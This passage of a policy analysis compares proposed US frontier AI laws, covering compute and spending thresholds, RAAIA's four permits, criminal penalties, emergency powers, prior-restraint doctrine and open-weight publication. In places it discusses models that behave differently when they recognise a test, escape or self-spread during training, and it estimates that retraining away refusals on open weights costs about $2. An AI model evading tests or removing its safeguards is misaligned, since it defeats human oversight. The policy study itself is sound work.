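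It also doesn't specify which spending counts. The figure could refer to one model's final training run, a year of training or everything the developer has ever spent. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million hours on an H100, or about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP at full speed and 9 × 10^26 at a more realistic half speed. If the figure refers to a single run, RAIA's duties would begin roughly where Aguirre would ban training. If it also covers experiments and failed runs, a company could cross the line with much smaller models.

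A spending line has several advantages. A developer can tell from its own accounts whether the law applies, before it trains anything and without arguing about benchmarks. If the law adds up all of a developer's spending, the developer can't escape it by splitting a training run in two. A company that spends $1 billion on training can also afford auditors.

Legislators can also object to a law because it has no size threshold. In a Q&A on the Great American AI Act, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) criticized California's AB 2013 for lacking one. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and the federal proposal would override it.

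The main disadvantage is that a budget doesn't directly measure danger. If one company spent $1.1 billion on a model and another, with better engineers, built an equally dangerous one for $900 million, only the first would need a permit.

### The FRONTIER Act's size classes

The FRONTIER Act bases duties on both compute and company size. Rep. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that he wanted smaller companies to spend their time on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The Office of Rep. Obernolte calls the framework "risk-based" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), although above the compute threshold a company's size determines its duties.

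The table shows the classes in the July text, with California's SB 53 for comparison. Every class also requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The federal amounts cover the previous 36 months. The California figure, from Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*, covers the previous calendar year.

| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
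|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model it deploys; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act: large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published risk framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |
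| SB 53: large | More than $500 million | No minimum | A published risk framework |

According to Rep. Trahan's office, each federal class also has all the duties of the classes below it. Violating the reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per day. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a developer in any of the three classes if its model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

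The sponsors changed the thresholds after their June draft. In that draft, even the lowest class covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Companies with at least $500 million in revenue were classed as "large" and needed an outside verifier, according to a Roll Call story on ArcaMax. The July text extended the basic duties to companies with little or no revenue but required a verifier only for much larger companies. A developer with $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in spending would have needed a verifier under the June draft but not under the July text.

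The higher classes require both revenue and spending, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue can avoid them. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion from investors to train a very powerful model that it uses only for its own research. With less than $50 million in revenue, it isn't a large developer, so it doesn't need a risk framework or an audit, and it doesn't have to report risks from its internal use of the model. Because it never deploys the model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it either, and the government might hear nothing about it until an incident occurred.

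The Future of Life Institute (2024) had advised the US Senate to take the opposite approach and use several thresholds, including but not limited to training compute, with "each threshold independently sufficient" to bring a system under scrutiny. Replacing "both" with "either" in the FRONTIER Act's definitions would cover the laboratory. The change would also cover the few profitable companies that had spent relatively little on AI but had trained a model above 10^26.

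The text from the U.S. House of Representatives adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, so that a large company can't avoid duties by operating through a small one. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court might well ignore such an obvious mistake, but adding the words "directly or" would remove the doubt.

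Under the bill, AI spending also includes security and evaluation, so a company that had spent $990 million could cross the $1 billion line by adding $15 million of safety tests. This gives companies just below the line a small reason to put off safety work. Leaving both out of the total would remove that reason, but companies might then relabel ordinary engineering as security.

Trahan's revised version, one of three major frontier AI bills in early December 2026, is stronger in some respects. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. They mention no change to the size classes. Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, is not formally a sponsor of the new one.

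The revision also no longer overrides stronger state laws, which matters most to medium-sized developers. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $700 million on AI over three years and trained a model above 10^26 must publish a risk framework under California's SB 53. The July bill would have overridden that rule and put the company in the lowest federal class, which required no framework. Under the revision, the company would still have to publish one.

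### Who is covered and what it costs

RAAIA would have affected far more developers than the later proposals. Dozens of models were above its threshold in 2024, probably close to 200 are now, and even a small startup could afford to train one.

No known model had reached 10^26 operations in 2024, so the FRONTIER Act would have covered almost nobody then. It now covers the makers of the largest models, and about five companies are in the top class. Brookings estimates in *What is California's AI safety law* that California's similar law applies to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

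RAIA's coverage depends on whether its $1 billion threshold applies to a single training run or to all training costs. No known model's training run had cost close to $1 billion when the bill appeared in April 2025, and only the largest runs since then could have reached it. Counting all training costs would bring in several of the biggest companies.

Franklin's promise to spare startups therefore holds, but mostly because of the compute threshold. At the same chip price, a run of 10^26 operations costs at least $56 million, so the size classes mainly separate companies that are already rich. Most AI startups build on other companies' models, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't affect these startups directly, but ControlAI's application license would.

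The Center for AI Policy's page on RAIA links to an estimate of the bill's cost but doesn't give the total. Running the tests for RAAIA's medium tier would cost very little, by a rough calculation. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers 2,000 questions with 10,000 tokens each, at two operations per parameter per token, needs 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^7) = 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that in 47 minutes at full speed. Chips usually generate text much more slowly, but even at a twentieth of full speed the test would take about 16 hours and cost $31.

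Staff would cost much more. Suppose a company hires one person, at $200,000 a year, to file plans, run tests and deal with the agency. That is more than a third of a $560,000 training run, but only 0.02% of a $1 billion budget. The best argument for sparing small developers is that paperwork costs about the same for a small model as for a large one.

### Cheap models that are dangerous

The usual objection to a high spending line is that a dangerous model may be cheap to train. DeepSeek's R1 is a good example. At the same chip price, training its base model would cost a few million dollars, so a developer could pay for a hundred such runs and still be exempt from RAIA. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the model either, because its training used only about a thirtieth of the compute the Act requires.

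New designs could widen the gap. *Beyond FLOPs* describes Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as ordinary transformers after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means roughly a sixth of the compute. If the saving held for the largest models, a model that would have cost $5 billion could cost about $830 million, which is below RAIA's line.

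RAIA's exemption for narrow AI adds to the problem. A program that only designs viruses is narrow and probably cheap to build, so its developer could qualify for both exemptions. The phrase "limited applications" might exclude it, but the program does have few applications in the ordinary sense, even though one of them could kill a great many people.

Defenders of a spending line can reply that expensive models usually reach a dangerous ability first, so audits would reveal it before small developers could afford to copy it. If better algorithms and cheaper chips together cut costs by a factor of 4.5 each year, an ability that first costs $1 billion would cost $10 million about three years later. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, that drop would take less than two years.

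That warning is valuable only if someone acts on it. According to the Center for AI Policy, RAIA would create a team of government experts to follow AI trends and inform federal agencies. Officials could then learn that a danger was spreading to cheaper models, but developers below the line would still have no duty to test for it. RAAIA's monthly tests would fill much of this gap because they could apply to general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP and to specialized biology models of any size, while RAIA's audits remained limited to the biggest spenders. Written tests would still miss some dangers, and experiments that measure how much a model helps real people cost far more than $31, so the government would probably have to pay for those itself.

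## Permits and licenses for high-concern models

RAAIA's permit process can interrupt a training run that began without a permit. Suppose a company registers a plan to train a model using 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips, which would take about 116 days. On day 90, in the third monthly test, the model scores 82% on a listed benchmark. The model is now high-concern, so the company must stop training and apply for permits.

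### Four permits for one model

The table summarizes Mowshowitz's account of the four permits the company needs. The new agency would write the detailed criteria and update them at least once a year.

| Permit | What it covers | What reviewers score | What requires a new application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of chips | Customer checks, cybersecurity, protection against theft | A substantial change or addition to the chips |
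| Training | One system with the features declared in advance | Intended capabilities, forecasts, compute budget, protection against escape | A feature missing from the original permit |
| Possession of weights | One set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, theft prevention, limits on access, the danger of the weights | A different set of weights |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a stated set of users | Evidence of safe behavior, monitoring, ability to shut down, catastrophic risks | A substantial change to the model or its users |

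The hardware permit would cover only the company's 10,000 chips, so the company would have to apply again to add 2,000 more to make up for lost time. Jules Robins noticed that a developer might get around this permit, since research from Google suggested that a frontier model could be trained on scattered computers without collecting a large stock of specialized chips. Mowshowitz expects that method to remain inefficient and hard to scale for some time, but admits that if regulators could no longer monitor hardware, all their options would get worse.

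The training permit has the longest list of criteria. The company has to state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory that predicts how they will develop. It also needs a compute budget, a schedule, safeguards against the model escaping during training, and a way to detect intruders. It must plan who in the company and the government will learn what, and when. It must also be ready to respond if the model departs from the forecast, by halting the run if necessary.

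If the company's registered forecast was well below 82%, the test result would weaken its application, because the agency also scores an applicant's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities".

The permit for weights creates a timing problem, because a partly trained model's weights are already on the company's servers when the test result comes in. Unless the law includes a grace period, the company would be in breach from that moment. One of the criteria is how dangerous the weights are, which suggests several grades of danger within the high-concern tier. Mowshowitz thought the bill should define those grades if it meant to use them.

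To deploy the model, the company has to show that it is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend under plausible conditions. This is hard to show if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Reviewers also consider whether the model could speed up AI research, survive and spread by itself, or help someone build a biological weapon. Several other criteria, such as the ability to shut the model down, are nearly impossible for an open-weight model to meet.

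One deployment criterion is a plan to prevent use in places without adequate AI safety laws. Mowshowitz objected that a company with good precautions should be able to serve users anywhere. His objection is stronger when the model runs on the company's own servers, where the company can still enforce its rules, than when a copy runs on a foreign customer's machines.

The rule on new features may prove the most irritating part of the process. Mowshowitz used Google's Gemini model to interpret it. According to its output, even adding a button to clear chat history might require a new training permit, while making the model more efficient might not. An efficiency gain matters much more for safety, because it can let the same hardware run a more capable system. A better rule would require a new application when a change could add a dangerous capability or weaken a safeguard.

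### Three judges and 60 days

Three randomly selected "AI Judges", who are people despite the title, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They would have 60 days. They could approve it, reject it, ask for revisions or approve it with conditions, such as:

- outside evaluations and audits
- penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into the company's systems
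- limits on compute use
- watermarks that identify the model's output

The agency would have to explain why it left out any precaution on the bill's list. It could also make insurance mandatory, which Mowshowitz warmly supports. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident would have its own reason to inspect the company's precautions.

If the company files the first three applications together, it waits 60 days, trains for the remaining 26, and then waits another 60 for the deployment permit. The model would be ready to release after 146 days instead of 26. If the agency took the four applications one at a time, the model would be ready after 266 days. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day, so the first wait alone would cost $28.8 million, more than half the cost of the whole training run. The company could reduce the loss by renting the chips to others, if its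 hardware permit allowed that.

The bill covers cases where the agency lacks the capacity to finish a review within 60 days, which required a rule for overdue applications. Counting them as approved would let dangerous models through when the agency is understaffed, while leaving them pending would make a staff shortage act as a ban. Leaving them pending is safer, but it gives companies good reason to demand a well-funded agency.

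Later versions would need permits too. A company that substantially updated its model every two months would have a deployment application under review almost all the time.

A rejected applicant can appeal to a board with fixed membership, which may consider the case from the beginning, and then to the courts.

### Criminal penalties

RAAIA backs the permits with criminal law. The table gives the main offenses that Mowshowitz lists.

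| Offense | Class | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take available steps to comply | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Training a model after the agency has refused a permit | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Knowingly violating the conditions of a permit | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
| Knowingly making a false statement on an application, or falsely promising safety precautions | Felony | 10 to 25 years |
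| Using or improving a frontier model without a permit | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |
| Recklessness that leads to a failure to meet a requirement | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |
| Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application | Misdemeanor | 6 months to 1 year |

Misdemeanors also carry fines. The felonies depend mostly on what a person knew or intended, which prosecutors would have to prove. Mowshowitz therefore guessed that only people who deserved prison would really fear it. He was less comfortable about prosecuting an engineer who disregards a permit condition, and hoped prosecutors would pursue the people in charge instead.

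The gap between the two penalties gives companies a reason not to apply. A company that expects a refusal risks a year in prison for its managers if it trains without applying, and at least ten years if it trains after being refused. A refused company knows that it may not train the model, while someone who never applied may not have known that the model needed a permit. That justifies leniency toward an ignorant user, but not toward a laboratory that knows the law and avoids the agency. Making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern model without a permit would remove the incentive not to apply, and small users could still face only the lesser charge.

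The punishments for false and misleading statements also differ greatly given how similar the two can be. A company that reports 100 successful safety tests and leaves out 40 failures has written nothing untrue, but the omission could mislead the judges as badly as an invented result.

### Emergency powers

The president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and a longer emergency would need congressional approval. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require precautions, seize weights, limit access to hardware or order a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the bill's scheme that the administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk.

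Critics and drafters gave different durations for the emergency powers. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason magazine that they would last six months. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. This is consistent with the one-year limit if the agency's administrator may act alone for two months and the president may then continue the emergency. Under that reading, the administrator could halt an entire industry for two months without approval from any elected official.

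Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency and knows that a government can invent one to escape ordinary law. But he thinks a president faced with an imminent threat from an AI system would act anyway, and he would rather have the power written down than have officials use it under another name. This is a good argument for an emergency power, but a weaker one for a power this broad. The power to shut down a particular model that is causing harm needs few limits beyond prompt court review, but a moratorium on a whole industry should probably need the president's approval from the start.

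According to the Center for AI Policy, the successor bill, RAIA, sets out specific procedures for intervention and provides compensation for innocent parties. A company ordered to idle 10,000 chips because of another company's dangerous model would lose $480,000 a day. Compensation makes such an order fairer and makes the government consider the cost of keeping it in force.

### What each draft asks the state to know

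RAAIA requires officials to judge whether a developer can predict and control a model that is not yet complete. The other drafts require approval at different points, so officials need different knowledge to make those decisions.

| Draft | Approval needed before | Who weighs the evidence | What the state has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAIA | Use of the hardware, training, possession of weights, deployment | Three judges with private evaluators | Whether the developer's forecasts and safeguards are good enough at each stage |
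| ControlAI | Training, running a large data center, building a product on a licensed model | The national regulator | Whether a safety case is sound, who uses large clusters, and how products change a model's abilities |
| *Keep the Future Human*, tier RT-3 | Training and deployment | National authorities | Whether a safety plan is adequate and whether the risk is below a stated limit |
| RAIA | Deployment | Private auditors, then a federal office | Whether the auditors are competent and their findings justify release |

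Officials can check a request for ControlAI's compute license by counting chips, inspecting the data center and looking at its customer records. Requests for the training license are much harder to assess, because the regulator has to decide whether a written argument about a model that hasn't been trained yet is convincing. The application license requires less scientific judgment per case, but the regulator would have many more cases to review.

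Under Aguirre's proposal, RT-2 systems need a safety case before deployment. RT-3 systems also need an approved safety and security plan before training, and their safety case must cover controllability, cybersecurity and a kill switch that nobody can remove.

A numerical limit on risk makes the licensing decision clearer but compliance harder to prove. Suppose the authorities allowed one chance in a million of major harm per task. A developer relying only on testing would need about three million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that limit. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including attempts by hostile users, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as outside them. A convincing case would therefore have to rest partly on how the system works, but researchers have only a limited understanding of how large neural networks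 work. The authorities would either approve very few systems or accept weaker proof than the rule seems to require.

RAIA leaves most of the technical work to independent auditors. The federal office reviews their audits and can demand more safeguards before it issues a permit. This arrangement suits a government with few AI specialists, but only if the auditors are willing to fail a client. An auditing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company may not be. Letting the federal office assign auditors, or making companies change them every few years, would help.

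RAIA's permit also comes late. Its announced audit requirement applies before deployment, but by then the model exists and the company's own staff may be using it. Thieves could also steal the weights before an auditor certifies the model. The bill's minimum security standards for data centers reduce the risk of theft, but officials can't tell from them whether the model is safe for the company itself to use.

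### Whether a license is a prior restraint

Will Duffield's objection that RAAIA is a prior restraint deserves a fuller reply than Mowshowitz gave it, because the doctrine against prior restraints is one of the strongest in American law.

American courts treat an order that stops speech in advance as worse than a punishment imposed afterward, because the public never hears what the censor has blocked. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down an order that shut a newspaper. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. The government can sometimes meet that burden on national security grounds. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the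 case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

Some licensing of speech is lawful if it has the right safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to prove that the law did not protect the film. RAAIA sets a deadline and allows appeals, but the developer has to prove its case and sue if it loses. If a court applied the *Freedman* rules, the permit system would probably fail.

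Whether those rules apply depends partly on whether AI models are speech. Courts first faced a similar question over encryption programs, which once required a license to export from the United States. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish one, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that its source code was expression and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew that opinion, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

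*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to licensing. A magazine had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A legislature that regulates a model because it could help make a virus could make a similar argument.

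The argument that weights are speech is also weaker than it was for the programs in these cases. Programmers write source code and read it to learn from one another, while an algorithm produces weights, and nobody can learn what their author thinks by reading billions of them. Whether a model's output is speech is harder to decide, since it consists of words that people choose to read. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not yet ready to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

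The four permits therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to legal challenge. A permit for a chip cluster resembles ordinary industrial regulation, though a court would be suspicious if a government used it to silence a company it disliked. A deployment permit is the most vulnerable, particularly where it stops someone from publishing. If judges treated it as a safety rule that is neutral about ideas, the developer could be the one who has to sue, as the Supreme Court allowed for park permits in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). But *Thomas* also requires standards clear enough to guide officials and let courts review their decisions.

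Duffield's "abjectly" is too strong for the whole bill, but he has found a real weakness. RAAIA's most doubtful feature under this test is the amount of discretion it gives the agency, which worries Mowshowitz for other reasons.

### Scoring and favoritism

Under RAAIA, meeting the published requirements doesn't guarantee a permit. The agency also scores an applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz wrote that an administration could use these scores to refuse a permit to Elon Musk, or to keep newcomers out. Even honest officials would tend to favor established companies, because a new company has no reputation or record of forecasts.

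Under a points system, a company can also get a permit despite a fatal defect if it scores well on other criteria. Suppose the agency gives up to ten points for each of the eight training criteria and sets the pass mark at 60. A company that scores ten on seven criteria and zero on preventing the model's escape gets 70 points and a permit. This example supports Mowshowitz, who wanted more of the criteria to be firm requirements. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this result, but the agency would still have to decide how to treat reputation.

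The argument for giving officials discretion is that a company's lawyers can satisfy a fixed list of requirements without making its model safe. Mowshowitz argues that if officials may not consider whether a developer is acting in bad faith, the rules for everyone have to be strict enough to restrain the worst developer, so careful laboratories would have to take precautions that only reckless ones need. He could not find an arrangement that avoids both problems.

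A reasonable compromise would still let officials judge a company, but only on its past violations, concealed incidents and missed safety commitments, which they can document and a court can check. They could not consider its general standing or its owner's politics. A new company would start with a clean record instead of a low score.

The present alternative in the United States also involves discretion. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". A company in that position cannot prepare for the test or easily challenge the result. RAAIA's criteria are too loose, but a company could at least use them to contest a decision before a panel and then a judge.

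Chilson objected to how little Congress and the courts could do to restrain the agency, and called RAAIA the most authoritarian technology bill he had read. The clauses he cited would let an urgent rule take effect without the usual 60-day wait for congressional review. They would also bar courts from weakening a stricter rule without clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Another clause is meant to get around the ban on reissuing a rule that Congress has rejected, by treating a rule as new if any important threshold or consequence differs by at least 20%.

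That last clause is hard to defend. If Congress rejected a rule that lowered a compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP, the agency could respond with a threshold of 8 × 10^22, which is stricter than the one Congress rejected. Mowshowitz conceded the point and wanted the clause removed. He accepted the shorter wait for urgent rules because Congress could still overturn them later.

### Several chances at approval

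A developer that loses before the panel can go to the appeal board and then the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this wrongly follows criminal justice, which gives defendants extra protection because it is designed above all to avoid convicting innocent people. In licensing dangerous AI, he thinks approving a model that causes a catastrophe is the worse error. He would make the initial hurdles less strict but give companies fewer attempts.

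Random panels make the problem worse if developers can apply again. Suppose only 30% of the judges would approve a model and each panel decides by majority. A single panel would approve it about 22% of the time. If the developer could submit the application to three separate panels, it would have a 52% chance of at least one approval, even though most judges thought the model too dangerous. Random selection is still useful because it prevents the agency from choosing friendly or hostile judges. The law could keep that benefit by sending a repeated application back to the original panel unless the developer had made a material change.

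Robins read the structure more favorably. He thought it leaned toward refusal when officials disagreed, and he liked a provision that gives a second person in the agency legal standing to challenge a head who is not cautious enough. This means companies are not the only ones who can contest a decision. But he worried that confidentiality rules might keep the official responsible for the public interest from seeing the evidence needed to challenge an approval.

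Removing all appeals to the courts would be a mistake, because it would make the prior-restraint problem much worse and leave a company refused for political reasons with no recourse. Allowing a single quick appeal, and withholding the permit until it ends, would protect against both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals.

### Staffing a new agency

RAAIA would let its agency hire faster than usual and pay many employees 150% of the normal federal rate. It would also bar anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years from senior posts, and bar senior officials from owning AI-related stocks and from lobbying for three years after they leave. These restrictions reduce the danger of capture, but they exclude many of the people who best understand the newest models, because the field changes so much in three years.

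The private evaluators who help the judges would fill part of the gap. The restrictions should cover them too, because they could bring back the same conflict of interest if they also sold their services to the companies under review.

Without sharing his own view, Mowshowitz asked a political professional to read the bill. They called it well drafted and "a very good v1". Their main objection was to creating a new agency, because an existing one already has offices, managers and enforcement staff and could start much sooner. Mowshowitz thought this was a good argument, but he also thought a new agency might attract better people, move faster and develop its own culture, and he left the question open.

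### What Mowshowitz accepted and doubted

Despite these complaints, Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's structure. He strongly agreed with monitoring hardware, training, weights and deployment, with stricter requirements as capabilities grow, and with permits for dangerous models. He also wanted a point beyond which nobody may proceed, regular revision of the rules, protection for whistleblowers, and criminal penalties for people who openly and knowingly defy the law.

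He was less sure about the agency's broad discretion and the president's emergency powers, though he knew of no better alternative to either. He supported strict civil liability at the right level but suspected that the bill's liability provisions and some of its thresholds went too far.

He has doubts about the parts that would determine how the permit system treats companies in practice. A law with a short list of firm tests and a law that lets an administrator refuse almost anyone could both be consistent with everything he endorsed. His support is therefore much stronger evidence for licensing in general than for RAAIA's version of it.

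### Approval powers in the 2026 bills

Congress now has several proposals of its own. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. According to Targeted News Service, their discussion draft dates from December 2, and Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare both with Rep. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

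| Proposal | Who examines the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

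The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the advocates' licensing schemes. Like RAAIA and RAIA, it would prohibit developers from releasing a model without permission. Its use of outside verifiers is closer to RAIA's approach, which would also have let private auditors do most of the examining. RAAIA went further than MONITOR by also requiring permits before training.

A duty to get approval and a power to block have different effects when officials do nothing. If the regulator has a backlog, a developer that needs a license has to wait, while a developer subject only to a blocking power can release its model. Delay therefore costs companies money under a licensing law and exposes the public to risk under a blocking power. The SAFE AI draft reduces that risk by having evaluators test models before deployment, so the Commerce Secretary should know about a danger in time to act.

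RAAIA's permits for training and possession of weights would cover internal deployment, when a company uses a model only for its own work. RAIA's deployment permit might not, depending on how the bill defines deployment. RAAIA also lets CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. ControlAI's prohibition on AI that develops other AI has a similar aim, but it would apply from the start, without an agency having to act.

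All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which partly answers the objection that RAAIA's agency would have to start from nothing. The SAFE AI draft still requires the government to find enough specialists to work inside every frontier company. The other two bills leave that task to the verifiers, as RAIA did with its auditors. The administration has also begun to push for external safety auditors, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them.

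Under the original July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers and set standards for their technical skill and independence, but each very large developer could choose its own verifier, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to go easy on their clients, which the department could counter by threatening to withdraw their licenses. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

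Defying such an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison, according to PRIA, a site that summarizes bills. Ten years is also the minimum sentence for a felony under RAAIA. The prison term would be the main deterrent, because $10 million is 0.1% of the $10 billion that a developer must have spent over three years to count as very large. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violating the SAFE AI Act and a "targeted" emergency authority for serious and immediate dangers. That wording suggests a narrower power than RAAIA's general moratorium.

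These similarities don't show that members of Congress borrowed from the advocates. Outside audits, blocking powers and emergency orders are familiar tools for regulating dangerous products, and AI companies have proposed federal frameworks too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers. He singled out independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

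The SAFE AI draft grants the broadest powers of the three, but most of them would take 18 months to start. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would be about 11 times bigger by then. In the meantime, the government would rely mainly on emergency halting orders. The Commerce Secretary could issue these almost immediately, but would have to do so without the evaluators who are supposed to find the danger first.

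## Publishing model weights in the high tiers

An order to halt a model works only if someone can carry it out. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic could comply because the weights were on servers it controlled. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on November 4, so nobody, including Moonshot, could now withdraw it the same way.

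Permits usually require the holder to watch for misuse and withdraw a product that proves dangerous, but a developer can do neither once it has published a model's weights.

Anyone with the weights can also easily remove a model's safeguards by retraining it to answer the dangerous requests its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose this takes 10 million tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters, like the one in the earlier worked example. By the rule of thumb, the retraining would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute that trained the model. Eight H100s at full speed could do that in about nine minutes, for a little over $2.

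MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that removing a model's guardrails sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it no longer refused such requests, but not that its instructions would have worked.

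### RAAIA's permit to hold weights

RAAIA's permit for weights depends partly on whether the applicant limits access to people who have their own permits. Publication gives the weights to everyone, so a developer that planned to publish would have difficulty getting this permit, even before the agency considered deployment.

The permit covers possession, so it would also affect Americans who download foreign models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably be high-concern because its general abilities are close to the frontier. If a foreign company published a model like it after RAAIA took effect, every American business or student who downloaded it would need a permit, and using it without one would be a misdemeanor. The agency would have to process thousands of applications for the same file or prosecute a few people as examples. A general permit for each published model, with conditions on the companies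 that host it, would be easier to run.

The bill's open-source clause is much more favorable to publication. Officials must fairly consider the risk that nobody can recall an open model and the benefits of "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development". They may not decide automatically, so they have to assess each open model against all the criteria. Mowshowitz writes that the rest of the clause mostly deals with systems that aren't fully open.

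The drafters' own position was closer to a ban. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), published 11 days before the bill's launch, recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had asked for views on open models. While defending an earlier draft of the bill, a member of the group had said that the draft would exempt existing open models because they could not be recalled, and that the aim was to stop open models from advancing further.

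### An open model against the deployment criteria

Mowshowitz assessed an open model against RAAIA's eight deployment criteria and found that it would fail five. The table also lists what might improve each result.

| Criterion | Result for an open model | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable alignment under plausible conditions | Fails, because users can train the alignment away | Safeguards that survive retraining |
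| Traceability | Fails | Identity checks at the first download |
| Preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws | Fails | Nothing practical |
| Preventing later changes that add risk | Fails | Safeguards that survive retraining |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Fails | Orders to cloud companies that run copies |
| Danger of speeding up AI research | Depends on the model | Tests without guardrails |
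| Danger of surviving and spreading by itself | Depends on the model | Tests without guardrails |
| Catastrophic risks such as biological weapons | Depends on the model | Tests without guardrails |

If each criterion were worth ten points, an open model could score at most 30 out of 80. Three points of partial credit on each failed criterion would raise the maximum to only 45. None of the criteria awards points for the benefits that the open-source clause requires officials to consider, so those benefits could affect the decision only if officials set the scores aside.

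Mowshowitz concludes that publishing the weights of a high-concern model has to be illegal if the criteria mean anything. He is right about models with a dangerous ability. But the tier also includes models with no known dangerous ability that qualify because they are near the frontier or scored 80% on a benchmark. For such a model, being unable to shut it down matters less, and a hearing could establish whether it is dangerous. It would still be refused under the scoring, so open developers would get a hearing they almost certainly can't win.

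A more honest bill would ban the publication of models with certain listed abilities and judge other open models mainly on what they can do after hostile retraining. Because a deployment permit covers a stated set of users, the agency could also let a developer share weights with a few vetted laboratories, each with its own permit to possess them. Mowshowitz thinks developers might also be able to share source code or training data, depending on the details.

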